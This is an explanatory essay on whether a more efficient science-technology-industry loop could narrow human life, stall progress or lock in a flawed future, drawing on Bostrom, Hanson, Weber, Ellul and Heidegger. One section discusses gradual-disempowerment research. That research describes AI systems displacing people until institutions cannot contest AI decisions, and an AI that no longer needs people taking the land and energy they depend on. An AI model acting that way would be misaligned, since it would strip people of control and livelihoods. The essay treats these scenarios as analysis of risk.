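# Could a more efficient industrial and technological system narrow human life, stagnate, or lock in a flawed future?

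## What the question asks and the terms it uses

In modern economies, science yields technology, industry builds it at scale, and industry in turn supplies the money and instruments for more science. This loop has produced much of the growth since the eighteenth century in what people can make and do, and governments, firms and universities keep trying to get more from it per hour and per pound. Writers across philosophy, economics and social theory disagree about what would happen if they succeeded thoroughly. Some expect a society that leaves little room for anything people do for its own sake, and that may stop developing or settle permanently into a form few would have chosen. Others think efficiency gave people their free time and choices in the first place.

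Suppose a biology laboratory employs thirty people and its funder pays by the published paper. The director looks for things to cut that don't help produce papers. She ends the Friday seminar on other fields, sells one of the two microscopes because each is idle a little more than half the time, and has a researcher stop studying an odd result in yeast that has led nowhere for two years. People start eating lunch at their desks. The laboratory then publishes a fifth more papers per person.

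The losses are harder to state. The lunches were pleasant, the seminar was mostly dull, and the yeast might have been contaminated. One laboratory can do this without much harm, because anyone who misses the seminar can work somewhere else. The dispute is about what happens when every laboratory, school and town does the same for a long time while competing with others that do it too.

### The loop between science, technology and industry

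The steam engine is an example of this loop. In 1712 Thomas Newcomen built an engine that pumped water out of a coal mine near Dudley. It turned less than 1% of the heat in its coal into work, but this hardly mattered at a mine, where coal was very cheap. In 1765 James Watt, an instrument maker who had been repairing a model of Newcomen's engine at the University of Glasgow, realised that it wasted most of its steam because every stroke heated and cooled the same cylinder. His engines condensed the steam in a separate vessel, and mines, mills and ironworks bought hundreds of them.

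Engineers designed these machines largely by rule of thumb, and nobody knew how efficient an engine could get. Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, took up that problem in 1824. In the form later physicists gave his result, an engine that takes in heat at absolute temperature T₁ and gives off the remainder at T₂ can turn at most the fraction 1 − T₂/T₁ into work. With steam at 150 °C and a condenser at 40 °C (423 and 313 kelvins), the limit is about 26 per cent, however well the engine is built. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson built thermodynamics on Carnot's result around 1850, and engineers could then see that hotter inlets and cooler exhausts would allow greater efficiency. Rudolf Diesel started from Carnot's argument when he designed his engine in the 1890s. In an 1897 test it turned about a quarter of its fuel's heat into work, a much larger share than the steam engines of the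 day achieved.

J. N. Nielsen (2017), in *Where Do We Come From?*, an essay on the long-run prospects of civilisation, calls this loop the "STEM cycle" and treats it as the distinguishing feature of what he calls industrial-technological civilisation. In his account, each stage selects from the one before. Scientists seek to understand nature for its own sake, and technologists develop only the parts of that knowledge that have practical uses. Engineers then choose the most robust and reproducible technologies and use them to build an industrial infrastructure. Scientists pick the industrial products that make better instruments, and the cycle starts again. Mathematics is the common language of all the stages.

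The STEM cycle can be loosely or tightly coupled. In a loose cycle, as Nielsen describes it, technologies go unused because nobody is interested in them, and physicists may use mathematics that has been available for generations. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces in 1854, some sixty years before Einstein needed it. In this loose sense, every civilisation has had a STEM cycle. The industrial revolution tightened it, and today the research department of a large company can contain the whole cycle for one problem. Nielsen writes that people can now "engineer the STEM cycle itself in order to maximize (or to specialize) its productivity".

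That sentence describes the project whose consequences are in dispute, and Nielsen supports it. He regards stagnation as the greatest danger civilisation faces and wants people to continue the cycle, or speed it up, to avert it. He also wants many independent centres of civilisation, so that humanity can try as many social and political arrangements as possible. His picture of the loose cycle is still useful to people who worry about the tight one, because a manager would cut the idle technologies and unused mathematics.

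In a second account, *Technology and Change* (2005), the engineer Andrzej Wierzbicki splits the loop into two, one between technology and science and the other between technology and its social and economic uses. Both are positive feedback, in which results strengthen their own causes, as in an avalanche. In negative feedback, results counteract their causes and hold a system steady, as when the body regulates its temperature. His own steam example is Watt's mechanical speed control, a negative feedback device that kept engines from speeding out of control. Engineers had the device before scientists studied stability or feedback as a general idea. Wierzbicki uses cases like this, such as the wheel preceding the concept of the circle and the telescope preceding Galileo's astronomy, to argue that technology is more than applied science.

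Wierzbicki argues that the loop between technology and science runs slowly because each responds to the other after long delays. The loop through social and economic use also starts slowly. Cellular telephony, for example, took almost fifty years to go from technical possibility to mass adoption. But once a product starts to sell, revenue pays for further development, which brings more revenue, and adoption becomes a runaway process. Wierzbicki locates the danger in what he calls a blind social fascination with successful products, which he thinks social theorists have mistaken for a force inside technology itself. He thinks markets restrain the process somewhat, but high-technology markets tend towards monopoly or oligopoly, and a good deal depends on the ethics of the entrepreneurs, managers and bankers who sell the technology.

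The paper relies on examples and does not measure either loop, so its ranking of their speeds is an informed engineer's judgement. If the ranking is roughly right, "making the loop run faster" is ambiguous, because it could refer to either loop. Money comes back soonest through sales, so a society could greatly speed up product development while basic science gained very little, and the headline figures for innovation might still look excellent.

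### Efficiency and the things it can leave out

Efficiency is the amount of a stated output that someone obtains from given resources, so it depends on which output is counted. A power station that burns fuel worth 100 units of heat, makes 25 units of electricity and releases the other 75 into a river is 25 per cent efficient at producing electricity. If the operator pipes 60 of those 75 units into nearby houses and counts that heating as output, the station is 85 per cent efficient. It still makes the same amount of electricity, so someone who did not care about heating the houses would see no improvement.

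Similarly, the director's laboratory became more efficient at producing papers. We can't tell from her count of papers whether it also became more efficient at producing findings that hold up, or scientists who can run their own laboratories. Two people can agree on every figure in her report and still disagree about whether she improved the laboratory.

Efficiency is also hard to measure in research. Wierzbicki describes a dispute over "hard systems thinking", the mathematical modelling of engineering systems. The systems theorist Peter Checkland had defined it as the belief that every problem comes down to comparing how efficiently different means achieve a designated set of objectives. According to Wierzbicki, practitioners rejected this definition because people who create technology often do not know what objectives they will achieve. If the output is not yet known, it cannot be measured,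 so a manager who wants an efficiency ratio has to use a stand-in such as papers or patents.

If the list of outputs included everything anyone cares about, including the lunches and the seminar, a perfectly efficient society would by definition lose nothing worth having. Someone could therefore reply that the only fault is a list that is too short. The disagreement is then about whether any society could draw up a complete list and measure what is on it, and whether firms and funders under competitive pressure would reward the items that are hard to count. Most arguments against thorough optimisation are really arguments that firms and funders would not reward those items.

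In philosophy, something has final value if it is worth having for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is worth having for what it leads to. Money is the usual example of something with instrumental value. Many things have both kinds. People want health, for example, because illness is miserable in itself and because it can keep them from working. Efficiency has instrumental value at most, and it is worth no more than what it helps produce.

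The other distinction is between non-instrumental and useless activity. People do non-instrumental activity for its own sake, as with play, friendship, art or curiosity, and it may or may not have useful effects. Useless activity has no good effects, whatever its motive. A weekly report that nobody reads is useless, though its author writes it for a practical reason. A crystallographer who works on a protein because she likes the puzzle may give a drug company its next product. When the director cuts everything without a visible link to papers, she removes both the unread report and the crystallographer's work, and she may be unable to tell them apart beforehand. Those who object to such cuts therefore have two separate complaints. The first is that the cuts destroy future usefulness, which an efficiency-minded director should care about too. The second is that the puzzle was worth doing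 even if nothing ever came of it, and the director can't answer that complaint by forecasting future papers.

Slack is time, money or capacity that nobody has committed to the measured output. Some slack is waste, but some has benefits that aren't counted in that output, as the laboratory's microscopes show. In a standard queueing model, people arrive at random to use one machine and their sessions vary randomly in length. The average wait is then u/(1 − u) times the average session, where u is the share of time the machine is in use. Before the sale, each microscope had its own queue and was in use 47.5 per cent of the time, so the average wait was about nine tenths of a session. The one remaining microscope is in use 95 per cent of the time, and the average wait is nineteen sessions. Output per microscope has doubled, but hardly anyone can now look at something on the day they think of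 it.

Diversity covers how many kinds of thing there are, how evenly they are represented and how different they are from one another. One of these can be high while another is low. A laboratory that splits its work on one protein into seven projects has more projects, but they differ little from one another. A town may still have forty restaurants while one chain serves nine in ten meals. Claims that modern life has become more or less varied often rest on whichever of the three is easiest to count.

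### Stagnation, flawed realisation and lock-in

The gloomier predictions use terms that come largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he defined an existential risk as one that could either wipe out intelligent life from Earth before its time or permanently ruin most of its chances of developing well. He divided these risks into four classes using the idea of technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. In one class, humanity goes extinct before reaching maturity. In another, which he called subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later ruins them. The other two classes matter most for arguments about efficiency.

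In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. Bostrom listed three ways this could happen. Civilisation could collapse and never recover, collapse and recover repeatedly without getting further, or plateau above its present level but far below what was possible. Critics of optimisation have the plateau in mind, since it could happen without a disaster. People could still live comfortably in a society that had run out of new ideas.

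In flawed realisation, humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed. Bostrom used "dismally" to mean that people achieve only a small part of the value they could have achieved, and "irremediably" to mean that nobody can feasibly put it right later. One form is unconsummated realisation, where a civilisation has mature technology but never puts it to good use. His example is an enormously wealthy and capable world of machine intelligences that lack consciousness, so nobody can enjoy it. In the other form, ephemeral realisation, people use the technology well at first, but the good state is unsustainable from the outset and decays.

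*Democratising Risk*, a critical study of research on existential risk, calls Bostrom's definitions techno-utopian. One possible reason is how his definition treats a society that stopped for good at the technology of 1950 and lived contentedly on it for a million years. It would count as an existential catastrophe, in the same broad category as extinction. A reader who finds that absurd can still use "permanent stagnation" to describe what happened without calling it a catastrophe.

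Lock-in is a state of society that, once reached, is very hard to leave for a very long time. Railway gauge is a small, mild example. Isambard Kingdom Brunel laid the Great Western Railway with rails about seven feet apart, which gave a steadier ride at speed, but the company finally abandoned his gauge in 1892 because most of the country had built to a narrower one. For whole civilisations, writers often connect lock-in with a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making power at its highest level, because such a power would have no outside rival to unseat it. Lock-in need not be bad, and most people would be glad to make the abolition of slavery impossible to undo. But it always gives up some option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, so even people who like the present arrangements have a reason to hesitate before making them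 permanent.

### Three claims and four views

Writers who fear thorough optimisation tend to treat three claims as one, namely that life will narrow, that progress will stall, and that the result will last. Any of them can be true without the others. American factories stopped making cars for civilians in February 1942 and resumed in 1945. Civilian life narrowed sharply in those years, but engineers improved radar and chemists learned to mass-produce penicillin, and the narrowing ended with the war. Progress can also stall and later resume. The Romans finished the Pantheon around AD 126, and Europe had no wider dome until Filippo Brunelleschi completed his in Florence in 1436. A stall may also be partial. Nielsen (2017), in *Stagnant Supercivilizations and Interstellar Travel*, imagines one civilisation whose science stops while it spreads through space, and another that keeps making discoveries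 but never leaves home.

Bostrom's classes combine these claims in different ways. Permanent stagnation is a stall plus lock-in, with or without narrowing. Flawed realisation is lock-in plus continued advance to technological maturity, and narrowing is only one of the flaws it could contain. The same society cannot suffer both fates, so a critic who warns of both has to treat them as alternatives and explain separately how each would come about.

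Narrowing, stagnation and lock-in also need separate evidence. Figures on working hours or the variety of research topics are evidence about narrowing and perhaps stagnation, but they provide very little evidence about permanence. Someone who thought narrowing was 60 per cent likely, and that one narrowing in ten would be permanent, would put the chance of permanent narrowing at 6 per cent. These numbers are invented, but a drop of this size is typical when such probabilities are multiplied.

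Four views dominate the argument. One is that competitive selection, in which agents or practices that gain resources faster become a larger share of the whole, will eventually remove whatever doesn't help them gain resources. Bostrom published scenarios of this kind in 2004, describing a technologically advanced future with nobody left to enjoy it. Other writers, mostly philosophers and social theorists, worry more that people who grow used to asking what is efficient lose the ability to defend anything on other grounds. A third view is that a system devoted wholly to exploitation (using the best option already known) has nothing left for exploration (trying unproven options), and so stops finding anything new. Defenders of efficiency answer that producing more per hour is what gave people free time, and that lives were narrower when nearly everyone had to spend the day producing food.

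## The view that competition removes whatever does not pay

Competition can narrow the world even if nobody wants it to. Suppose the laboratory director had liked the Friday seminar and kept it. Her funder favours laboratories that publish more papers per pound, so she wins slightly fewer grants than her rivals and trains slightly fewer students. Most of the next generation of directors come from laboratories without a seminar, and few think of starting one. After thirty years such seminars have almost vanished, without any director disliking them or any funder asking for their removal.

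Persuading directors that seminars are worthwhile would not help much, because the ones who listened would be the ones who lost grants.

### Bostrom's two scenarios

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, applied this reasoning to the whole future of intelligent life. He argued against what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution and technology will keep improving things because they have so far. Past success may have been luck. Even if life died out on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, any observers would live on one of the others and look back on an unbroken record of success. Even a trend that was nearly inevitable until now could reverse. Bostrom did not predict a reversal, and he saw no strong reason to assume either that competition leads somewhere bad by default or that it doesn't.

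Bostrom's scenarios involve uploading, which means scanning a brain in enough detail for a computer to run a copy of the mind. In the scenario of the mindless outsourcers, some people upload themselves and make many copies. Engineers then learn to separate minds into modules for arithmetic, language and so on, and to connect modules from different people. An upload who needs her accounts done rents an arithmetic module instead of keeping her own. Later she rents a language module, and eventually an executive module to run her personal life. Anyone who prefers to do her own thinking gradually loses ground to those who rent everything. The result could be the wealthy world without consciousness that Bostrom later gave as his example of unconsummated realisation. He had no objection to machines replacing biological people, since he thought a conscious mind on silicon would matter just as much.

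This scenario assumes that mental modules can work well with modules they did not develop alongside, which is a guess about engineering. A mathematics module might work well only with its original language module, and then the most efficient unit could stay roughly the size of a human mind. Bostrom allowed for this, but he suspected that human minds are the best design only under the limits of human neurons. Companies are loosely comparable. They buy some services and keep others in house because finding suppliers and writing contracts costs money, and a century of outsourcing has not split them into firms that each do a single task. The scenario also assumes that efficient modules can do without consciousness, and nobody knows whether they can.

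In the all-work-and-no-fun scenario, the workers remain conscious but no longer do anything for its own sake. Bostrom listed humour, love, games, art, dancing, friendship, parenting and sport among the activities that give human life much of its meaning. People enjoy these activities because doing so helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but in future the fittest way to live might be endless drudgery "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

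Bostrom takes no reassurance from the long history of dancing and joking, because he thinks humans now live in an evolutionary disequilibrium, with desires that do not fit their surroundings. Someone who wanted as many descendants as possible today would donate to a sperm or egg bank at every opportunity, but hardly anyone does. Couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. Bostrom expects that if technology and society stayed the same for long enough, evolution would produce people who wanted offspring directly or who hated contraception. Culture might produce a similar change faster. He points to the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control, whose women averaged nine children each in a 1950s study.

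Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. It has risen for about two centuries, partly because people take years to grow up and many want small families. Uploads could copy themselves at once, and their numbers might double in days. Even if a civilisation spread through space at the speed of light, its resources would grow only as a power of time, while its population could grow exponentially. Income per head would then fall until a new copy could barely pay for the computer it ran on, and a government that guaranteed every copy a minimum income would soon go bankrupt. On this account, modern leisure is the result of a period in which output happened to grow faster than the population.

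Play is much older than modern slack, though. People in the Pleistocene already did many things with no obvious use, and so do other animals. One explanation is costly signalling, where an animal shows its quality by doing something too demanding for a weaker one. The peacock's tail is the standard example. Advanced beings might also need to prove their quality to each other, and some might do it with music or jokes.

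Bostrom could not rule this out, but he gave three reasons for doubt. First, many such displays attract mates, and uploads would not need to mate. Second, cheaper proofs may become available. A bank already looks at a borrower's statements rather than her expensive watch, and auditors might one day inspect a mind directly. Third, a signal can be expensive without having any value in itself, as when rival Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest publicly destroyed large amounts of their own wealth. The second reason is probably the strongest, since it applies to ordinary people as well as uploads. But people still buy such watches, partly to impress others who will never see their bank statements.

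### Losing share and losing everything

Bostrom described two possible outcomes for "eudaemonic agents", his term for beings that keep their consciousness and their hobbies. Competitors could take their resources until the eudaemonic agents died out, as usually happens when one species outcompetes another. Or the eudaemonic agents could survive indefinitely, perhaps in the same numbers, while their share of the world's population and wealth kept shrinking.

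Two hypothetical towns, Alder and Birch, start with equal wealth. Alder reinvests its whole surplus and grows at 3.0 per cent a year, compounded continuously. Birch spends a tenth of its surplus on gardens, festivals and music that bring in no money, so it grows at 2.7 per cent. After t years, Birch has e^(−0.003t) times as much wealth as Alder.

| Years | Birch's share of the total | Birch's wealth compared with its start |
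|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43% | 15 times |
| 500 | 18% | 730,000 times |
| 1,000 | 5% | 530 billion times |

No real economy could grow this fast for a thousand years, but the towns' shares depend only on the gap between their growth rates and how long it lasts. The shares would be the same if both towns grew much more slowly with the same gap.

Birch has vastly more music and gardening than it began with, so someone who compares it with its own past would correctly see an enormous improvement. Bostrom would still call the outcome a disaster, because he would judge it against the best future that was possible, and by that standard everything Alder holds is a loss. He likened the fitness-maximisers to a fire that consumes space, sunlight and matter which eudaemonic agents could have used for something more meaningful.

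Birch's people do have a selfish reason to care about their share of the two towns' wealth. Suppose both towns rent their land in the same valley, and each spends the same fraction of its wealth on rent. At the start Birch can afford half the valley. After 1,000 years it is 530 billion times richer but can afford only about a twentieth. It can buy far more violins than before, but it has only a tenth as much land for gardens. The same applies to other things in fixed supply, and to military strength, which matters only relative to the other side's.

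If Birch owned its half of the valley and the courts always protected owners, it could keep every garden. Bostrom accepted that strict property rights might limit the damage to resources the eudaemonic agents never owned. He doubted that such rights would protect these agents in the long run from much stronger neighbours, who could use force or lobby for favourable laws. So a declining share should worry Birch mainly because it makes absolute loss more likely, and how much more likely depends on who enforces the property rights.

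### Starships, fishermen and a shrunken virus

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson models colonists who spread from star to star without any property rights, so each star goes to whoever arrives first. A colony grows for a while and then launches N ships. Many fail on the way, and A is the number of ships a colony must launch for one to survive on average. Colonists choose how long to stay, how far to travel, and how fast and tough to make their ships.

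Hanson argued that, far enough from the origin, N must equal A at the leading edge, so each colony there leaves one surviving successor on average. If colonies at the edge regularly left more than one, some could set off a little earlier with fewer ships and get ahead, and their descendants would become the new edge. This would continue until no colony at the front had any surplus to give up for speed. Colonists who stayed behind to build something lasting would lose their place at the front, even though nobody had defeated them.

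Hanson compared the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. His model therefore predicts large quiet regions full of unused resources behind the front, which he thought might explain why astronomers see no sign of anyone else. The model is less informative about how people would live in those regions. He assumed that stragglers remain as hurried as their ancestors, and he acknowledged that he had not carefully modelled property rights, coordination between colonies, or slower waves of colonists with different preferences. A later paper, *Space races*, adds that Hanson's colonists make short hops and so pass through many generations, which gives selection plenty of time to act. If journeys were long and generations few, colonists might follow quite different strategies.

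Smaller versions of the problem are common. Alexander (2014), in the blog essay *Meditations on Moloch*, called them multipolar traps. In these traps, competitors can gain an advantage by sacrificing something they all value, and those who refuse fall behind. Once everyone has made the sacrifice, the advantage disappears and they are all worse off.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, counts fourteen examples in Alexander's essay, including a group of fishermen who would all benefit from using filters but cannot punish those who don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred fish farmers share a lake. A filter costs £200 a month, and each farm without one costs every farmer on the lake £5 a month through dirty water. Each farmer loses £200 a month if everyone filters and £500 if nobody does. But a farmer who removes his filter saves £200 and bears only £5 of the damage he causes,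 so each has a reason to remove it, and they all end up worse off than if everyone had filtered.

Alexander thought four things had limited the harm from such traps: spare resources, physical limits on what competitors can sacrifice, the need to please customers, and coordination. He argued that technology weakens these restraints. Sotala, in *Technology will destroy human nature*, illustrates the point about physical limits with a 1967 experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman. Spiegelman gave RNA from a virus the raw materials to copy itself, moved some of the copies to a fresh supply, and repeated this many times. The RNA no longer had to make a protein coat or do anything except reproduce, so the strands that copied fastest took over. After 74 generations, a strand of 4,500 bases had shrunk to one of 220, which people called Spiegelman's monster.

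Sotala thinks certain constraints keep human minds within a small range of the possible kinds of mind. People cannot merge their minds, edit their desires or copy the best worker in the office. If technology lifted those constraints, he expects competition would remove the traits that depended on them. He doubts that any authority could prevent this, and expects humanity to disappear eventually.

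The experiment is good evidence that selection can quickly remove whatever an environment no longer requires. But Spiegelman supplied everything his 220-base strand needed to replicate. The strand could not infect a bacterium, so outside the laboratory it would have lost to the virus it came from. A society devoted entirely to work would have nobody to supply its raw materials, and getting them might require trust and curiosity that seemed useless in a shorter contest.

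### When institutions no longer need people

Competition between firms has left much room for play, partly because people have money to spend on it. A theatre, for example, beats its rivals by pleasing audiences. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this arrangement depends on people being useful, and that AI could end it without a sudden takeover. Farmers, shippers and baristas serve a coffee drinker because she has money to pay, which she earns because somebody needs her work. In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent.

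States have needed people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues attribute a good part of public education and wider political rights to that need. Without it, a state can become less responsive to its citizens, and they give the example of rentier states, which live on oil or similar income. In culture, ideas that badly harmed the communities that held them tended to disappear along with those communities. People also influence these systems openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues give more weight to the influence that comes from being needed, which is easy to miss because people have always had it.

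If AI systems do most work better and more cheaply, firms that keep people in charge of decisions will lose to firms that don't. Governments will face the same pressure from rival states. Young people may stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which gives employers another reason to buy machines. All this could happen even if no AI seeks power and each one does exactly what its owner asks. It is also hard to use one system, such as the state, to fix another, such as the economy. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people will depend on a government that no longer needs their work or taxes.

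Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment, much as Bostrom distinguished the two kinds of competitive loss. In the relative form, people may be richer than today but have less and less control over what the economy does. In the absolute form, AI activity bids up the price of land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities, even as the economy booms.

The evidence from oil states is mixed. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it remains one. Institutions can apparently outlast some of the needs that helped create them, at least for half a century. But Norway still taxes and employs its citizens, so it is only a partial test.

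*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats the problem chiefly as lost income, tracing a path from capable AI through lost jobs to people who cannot afford to survive. It places most of the remedy late on that path, in managing how AI enters society and meeting people's material needs. That would keep people fed but do nothing about their dependence on whoever pays them.

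Two other papers add intermediate steps. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) expects people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If those teams get more done but their output reflects different values from unaided human work, economically and culturally important work could drift while people still appear to be doing it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes institutions that come to see human deliberation as a slow, expensive bottleneck. They delegate more to AI, people lose the ability to judge the results, and eventually nobody can contest them. The early steps are easy to believe, since managers already describe meetings as slow and expensive. The claim that the loss becomes irreversible is a much bigger step. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only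 if people lose both their influence and any realistic means of ever restoring it, and it denies that dependence on AI must lead to that.

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects more directly in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. People interpret what is happening to them and organise against it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters have struck for rules on AI. Jedlička also expects the United States, the European Union and China to follow different paths because their institutions differ so much.

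He is right that a passive public is implausible, but resistance also has to succeed, and he concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that leverage. Differences between countries don't clearly help either. A country that holds back on AI to protect its people's role may be in the same position as Birch, with a neighbour like Alder. It would at least have gained time, and its example might be useful to other countries.

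*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models the point about leverage formally. In the model, institutions can protect people only while the AI's dependence on people, plus what it would lose in a conflict, exceeds the share of resources that people need. As AI becomes more productive, a given loss from conflict matters less to it. A very large economy doesn't remove the problem, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce those needs only so far. The conclusion that people end up worse off than before AI holds only if the AI neither needs nor cares about them and wants the resources they hold. If it doesn't want those resources, the partnership still ends, but people need not lose what they had.

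### Where the argument could fail

All these versions require competition to stay strong. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) makes the outcome of space settlement depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era, though he is more favourable than Bostrom to a competitive future. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks people who despair about Moloch implicitly assume nearly perfect competition, in which anyone who refuses to make a sacrifice for strength loses to someone who makes it. Most real competition is less intense. Kingdoms do not reliably expand until they break, and a town that is easy to defend can ignore a richer neighbour for a long time.

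A blog reply, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, suggests that niceness can win if people are merely 95 per cent selfish. This could mean that each fish farmer gives other people's losses a twentieth of the weight of his own. Removing his filter gains him £195 and costs the other 99 farmers £495, which he counts as about £25, so he still removes it. On a lake with a thousand farmers, he would count the harm as about £250 and leave the filter in. A little kindness can therefore be enough, depending on the farmer's gain and the total harm to others. But kinder farmers earn less, and over generations they may leave fewer successors.

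Selection also depends on children resembling their parents. Suppose that each year a thousandth of Alder's wealth passes to people who adopt Birch's habits, such as heirs who would rather paint than run the mill. Birch's share then falls to one third and stays there, because in this model it always settles at the fraction of Alder's wealth transferred each year divided by the gap in growth rates, here 0.1 per cent over 0.3 per cent. A net transfer from Birch to Alder would speed up Birch's decline. Bostrom raised drifting values as a danger to eudaemonic agents, but the values of ambitious families drift too. Hutterite birth rates fell a long way in the decades after the 1950s study, even though large families had made the sect grow so fast. An exact copy of an uploaded workaholic, by contrast, would also be a workaholic.

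The view also assumes that doing things for their own sake is a competitive disadvantage, which may be false. If gardens and music made Birch's people healthier or more inventive, so that the nine tenths they reinvest earned 3.34 per cent instead of 3.0, Birch would grow slightly faster than Alder. But Alder could then copy the gardens, and it would look for the cheapest garden with the same effect. Similarly, a firm that finds a lunch hour raises output will keep it, but will then test whether forty minutes works as well. Competition can therefore preserve a good deal of useful play, but it gives nobody a reason to protect play that has no use.

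Contentment does not stop the process by itself. Many people already work less than they could, and perhaps people will reach a point where they have enough. But those who never feel they have enough would go on growing, and after 2,000 years Birch would hold about a quarter of one per cent of the total. A sense of having enough can make that small share tolerable, provided that somebody protects it. Bostrom doubted that markets would. A million people might all want eudaemonic life to continue into the distant future, but each would see that her own contribution made almost no difference and would spend the money on something else. His remedy was a singleton that changed which activities were rewarded.

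At these growth rates, Birch takes about 230 years to fall to half of Alder's wealth, which leaves a long time to change the rules. Bostrom noticed that Birch might not use that time. If its council expects to lose to Alder eventually, it may cancel the festivals now to keep up, and life in the town would narrow long before selection had any effect on it.

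## The view that efficiency becomes the only standard people can apply

If Birch's councillors cancelled the festivals to keep up with Alder, they would know they were giving up something good. Other writers expect people to stop recognising such losses. Suppose the laboratory director's funder guarantees her budget for thirty years, whatever she publishes, so she no longer has to fear rivals. But she and her deputies have spent their careers counting papers. When someone proposes bringing back the Friday seminar, she asks how many papers it would produce. Nobody at the meeting can think of any other kind of reason to hold it, so the seminar stays cancelled.

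Removing the competition would not help this laboratory, because its members would still argue in the same narrow way. This kind of narrowing is also harder to prove, because a historian can count seminars more easily than the reasons people are able to give for holding them.

### Weber's mower and the iron cage

In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05), the German sociologist Max Weber described a farm labourer who mowed two and a half acres a day at 1 mark an acre. His employer wanted the harvest in quickly and raised the rate to 1.25 marks, expecting him to mow more in order to earn more. The man could have mowed three acres and earned 3.75 marks, but he mowed only two because that was enough to earn his usual 2.5.

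Weber asked how the employer's question came to seem the only sensible one, and his answer was partly religious. Some Protestants, Calvinists above all, treated steady work as a duty to God and took success in it as a sign of salvation. They also disapproved of spending their profits on pleasure, so they reinvested them. Their descendants lost the faith but had to keep the habits, because by then a manufacturer who ignored profit went out of business. Competitive selection is therefore part of Weber's explanation too.

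In *Economy and Society*, Max Weber distinguishes purposive-rational action from value-rational action. Purposive-rational action means weighing ends, means and side effects against each other. Value-rational action means doing something because one believes in it, whatever the consequences, as when a pacifist refuses to fight even though her refusal won't shorten the war. Weber thought calculation spread through offices as well as firms, because officials who follow written rules are faster and more predictable than those who follow custom or conscience. A clerk who applies a pension rule can't pay a widow extra because she deserves it. The rule also stops him from favoring his cousin, and preventing such favoritism is a large part of why people wanted rules.

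The phrase "iron cage" comes from Talcott Parsons's 1930 English translation of *The Protestant Ethic*. Weber had written *stahlhartes Gehäuse*, a casing or shell as hard as steel. The translation matters a little, because a person might grow to fit a shell but would stay the same in a cage. Weber thought the casing might last until people had burned the last ton of fossil fuel, but he allowed that new prophets might appear or old ideals revive.

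### Ellul's one best means

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul (1954) gave the broadest version of this view in *The Technological Society*. He used "technique" to mean all the methods, in every field of activity, that people arrive at by reasoning and that are the most efficient available at the time. These include machines, filing systems, sales training and ways of teaching children to read. People have always had techniques, but Ellul thought modern people differ because they look for the one best means in every part of life.

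Ellul's remarks on magic help explain why this search spreads. Anyone can see which of two axes cuts better, so people adopt the better one and their neighbours copy it. It is much harder to tell which of two rain rituals works better, and if no rain comes, people usually blame the magician and keep the ritual. Ellul observed that axes therefore improve and outlive the civilisations that made them, while rituals do neither. On this account, efficiency has an advantage in any argument because both sides can check the result, whereas the value of a dull Friday seminar, like that of a rain ritual, is harder to check.

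Ellul claimed that technique determines its own next step through two processes. He thought that once specialists have measured two methods, nobody really chooses between them, any more than people choose whether four is greater than three. He called this "automatism". He also described "self-augmentation", in which each technique creates problems that people can solve only with more technique. Cars, for example, led to traffic lights, driving tests, compulsory insurance and exhaust inspections, none of which early car buyers chose when they bought their cars.

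Eventually people apply technique to themselves. Ellul's chapter on "human techniques" covers vocational guidance, propaganda, amusement and sport. In an introduction to *Excerpts from Ellul's "Human Techniques"* (2024), Ted Lewis calls the end point "total integration", where designers have fitted machines and people to each other so well that no friction is left. Ellul feared that people would lose their spontaneity and their ability to reject a method as wrong when it plainly works.

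He denied being a fatalist. In a foreword to the American edition, he wrote that his forecast would fail if a general war broke out, if God intervened, or if enough people understood the threat and decided to assert their freedom. He did not tell them how to do this, and any reliable method for escaping technique would itself be a technique.

### Heidegger and the future as something to optimise

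Martin Heidegger focused on how things appear to people before they choose a method. His main example in *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954) is a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine. The plant's engineers see the river as a supply of water pressure, whereas an old wooden bridge joined the two banks and left the river as it was. Heidegger called things seen in this way "standing reserve", meaning stock kept ready for use, and he called the outlook in which everything appears as standing reserve "enframing".

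Heidegger used the term "enframing" for a way of seeing in which everything appears as stock to be used. Even when tourists admire the Rhine, it is stock for the holiday industry. A forester may walk the same paths as his grandfather, but the demand for paper now determines his work. People also start to appear as stock, and Heidegger cited the phrase "human resources" as a symptom. Rivers and people can then no longer matter to them in any other way. They are unlikely to notice this loss, because they think they are simply seeing what is there.

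Heidegger did not think people could stop judging everything by efficiency just by trying harder, since trying to control technology treats it as one more thing to manage. He had some hope for art and patient reflection. In an interview that *Der Spiegel* published after his death in 1976, he said only a god could still save us.

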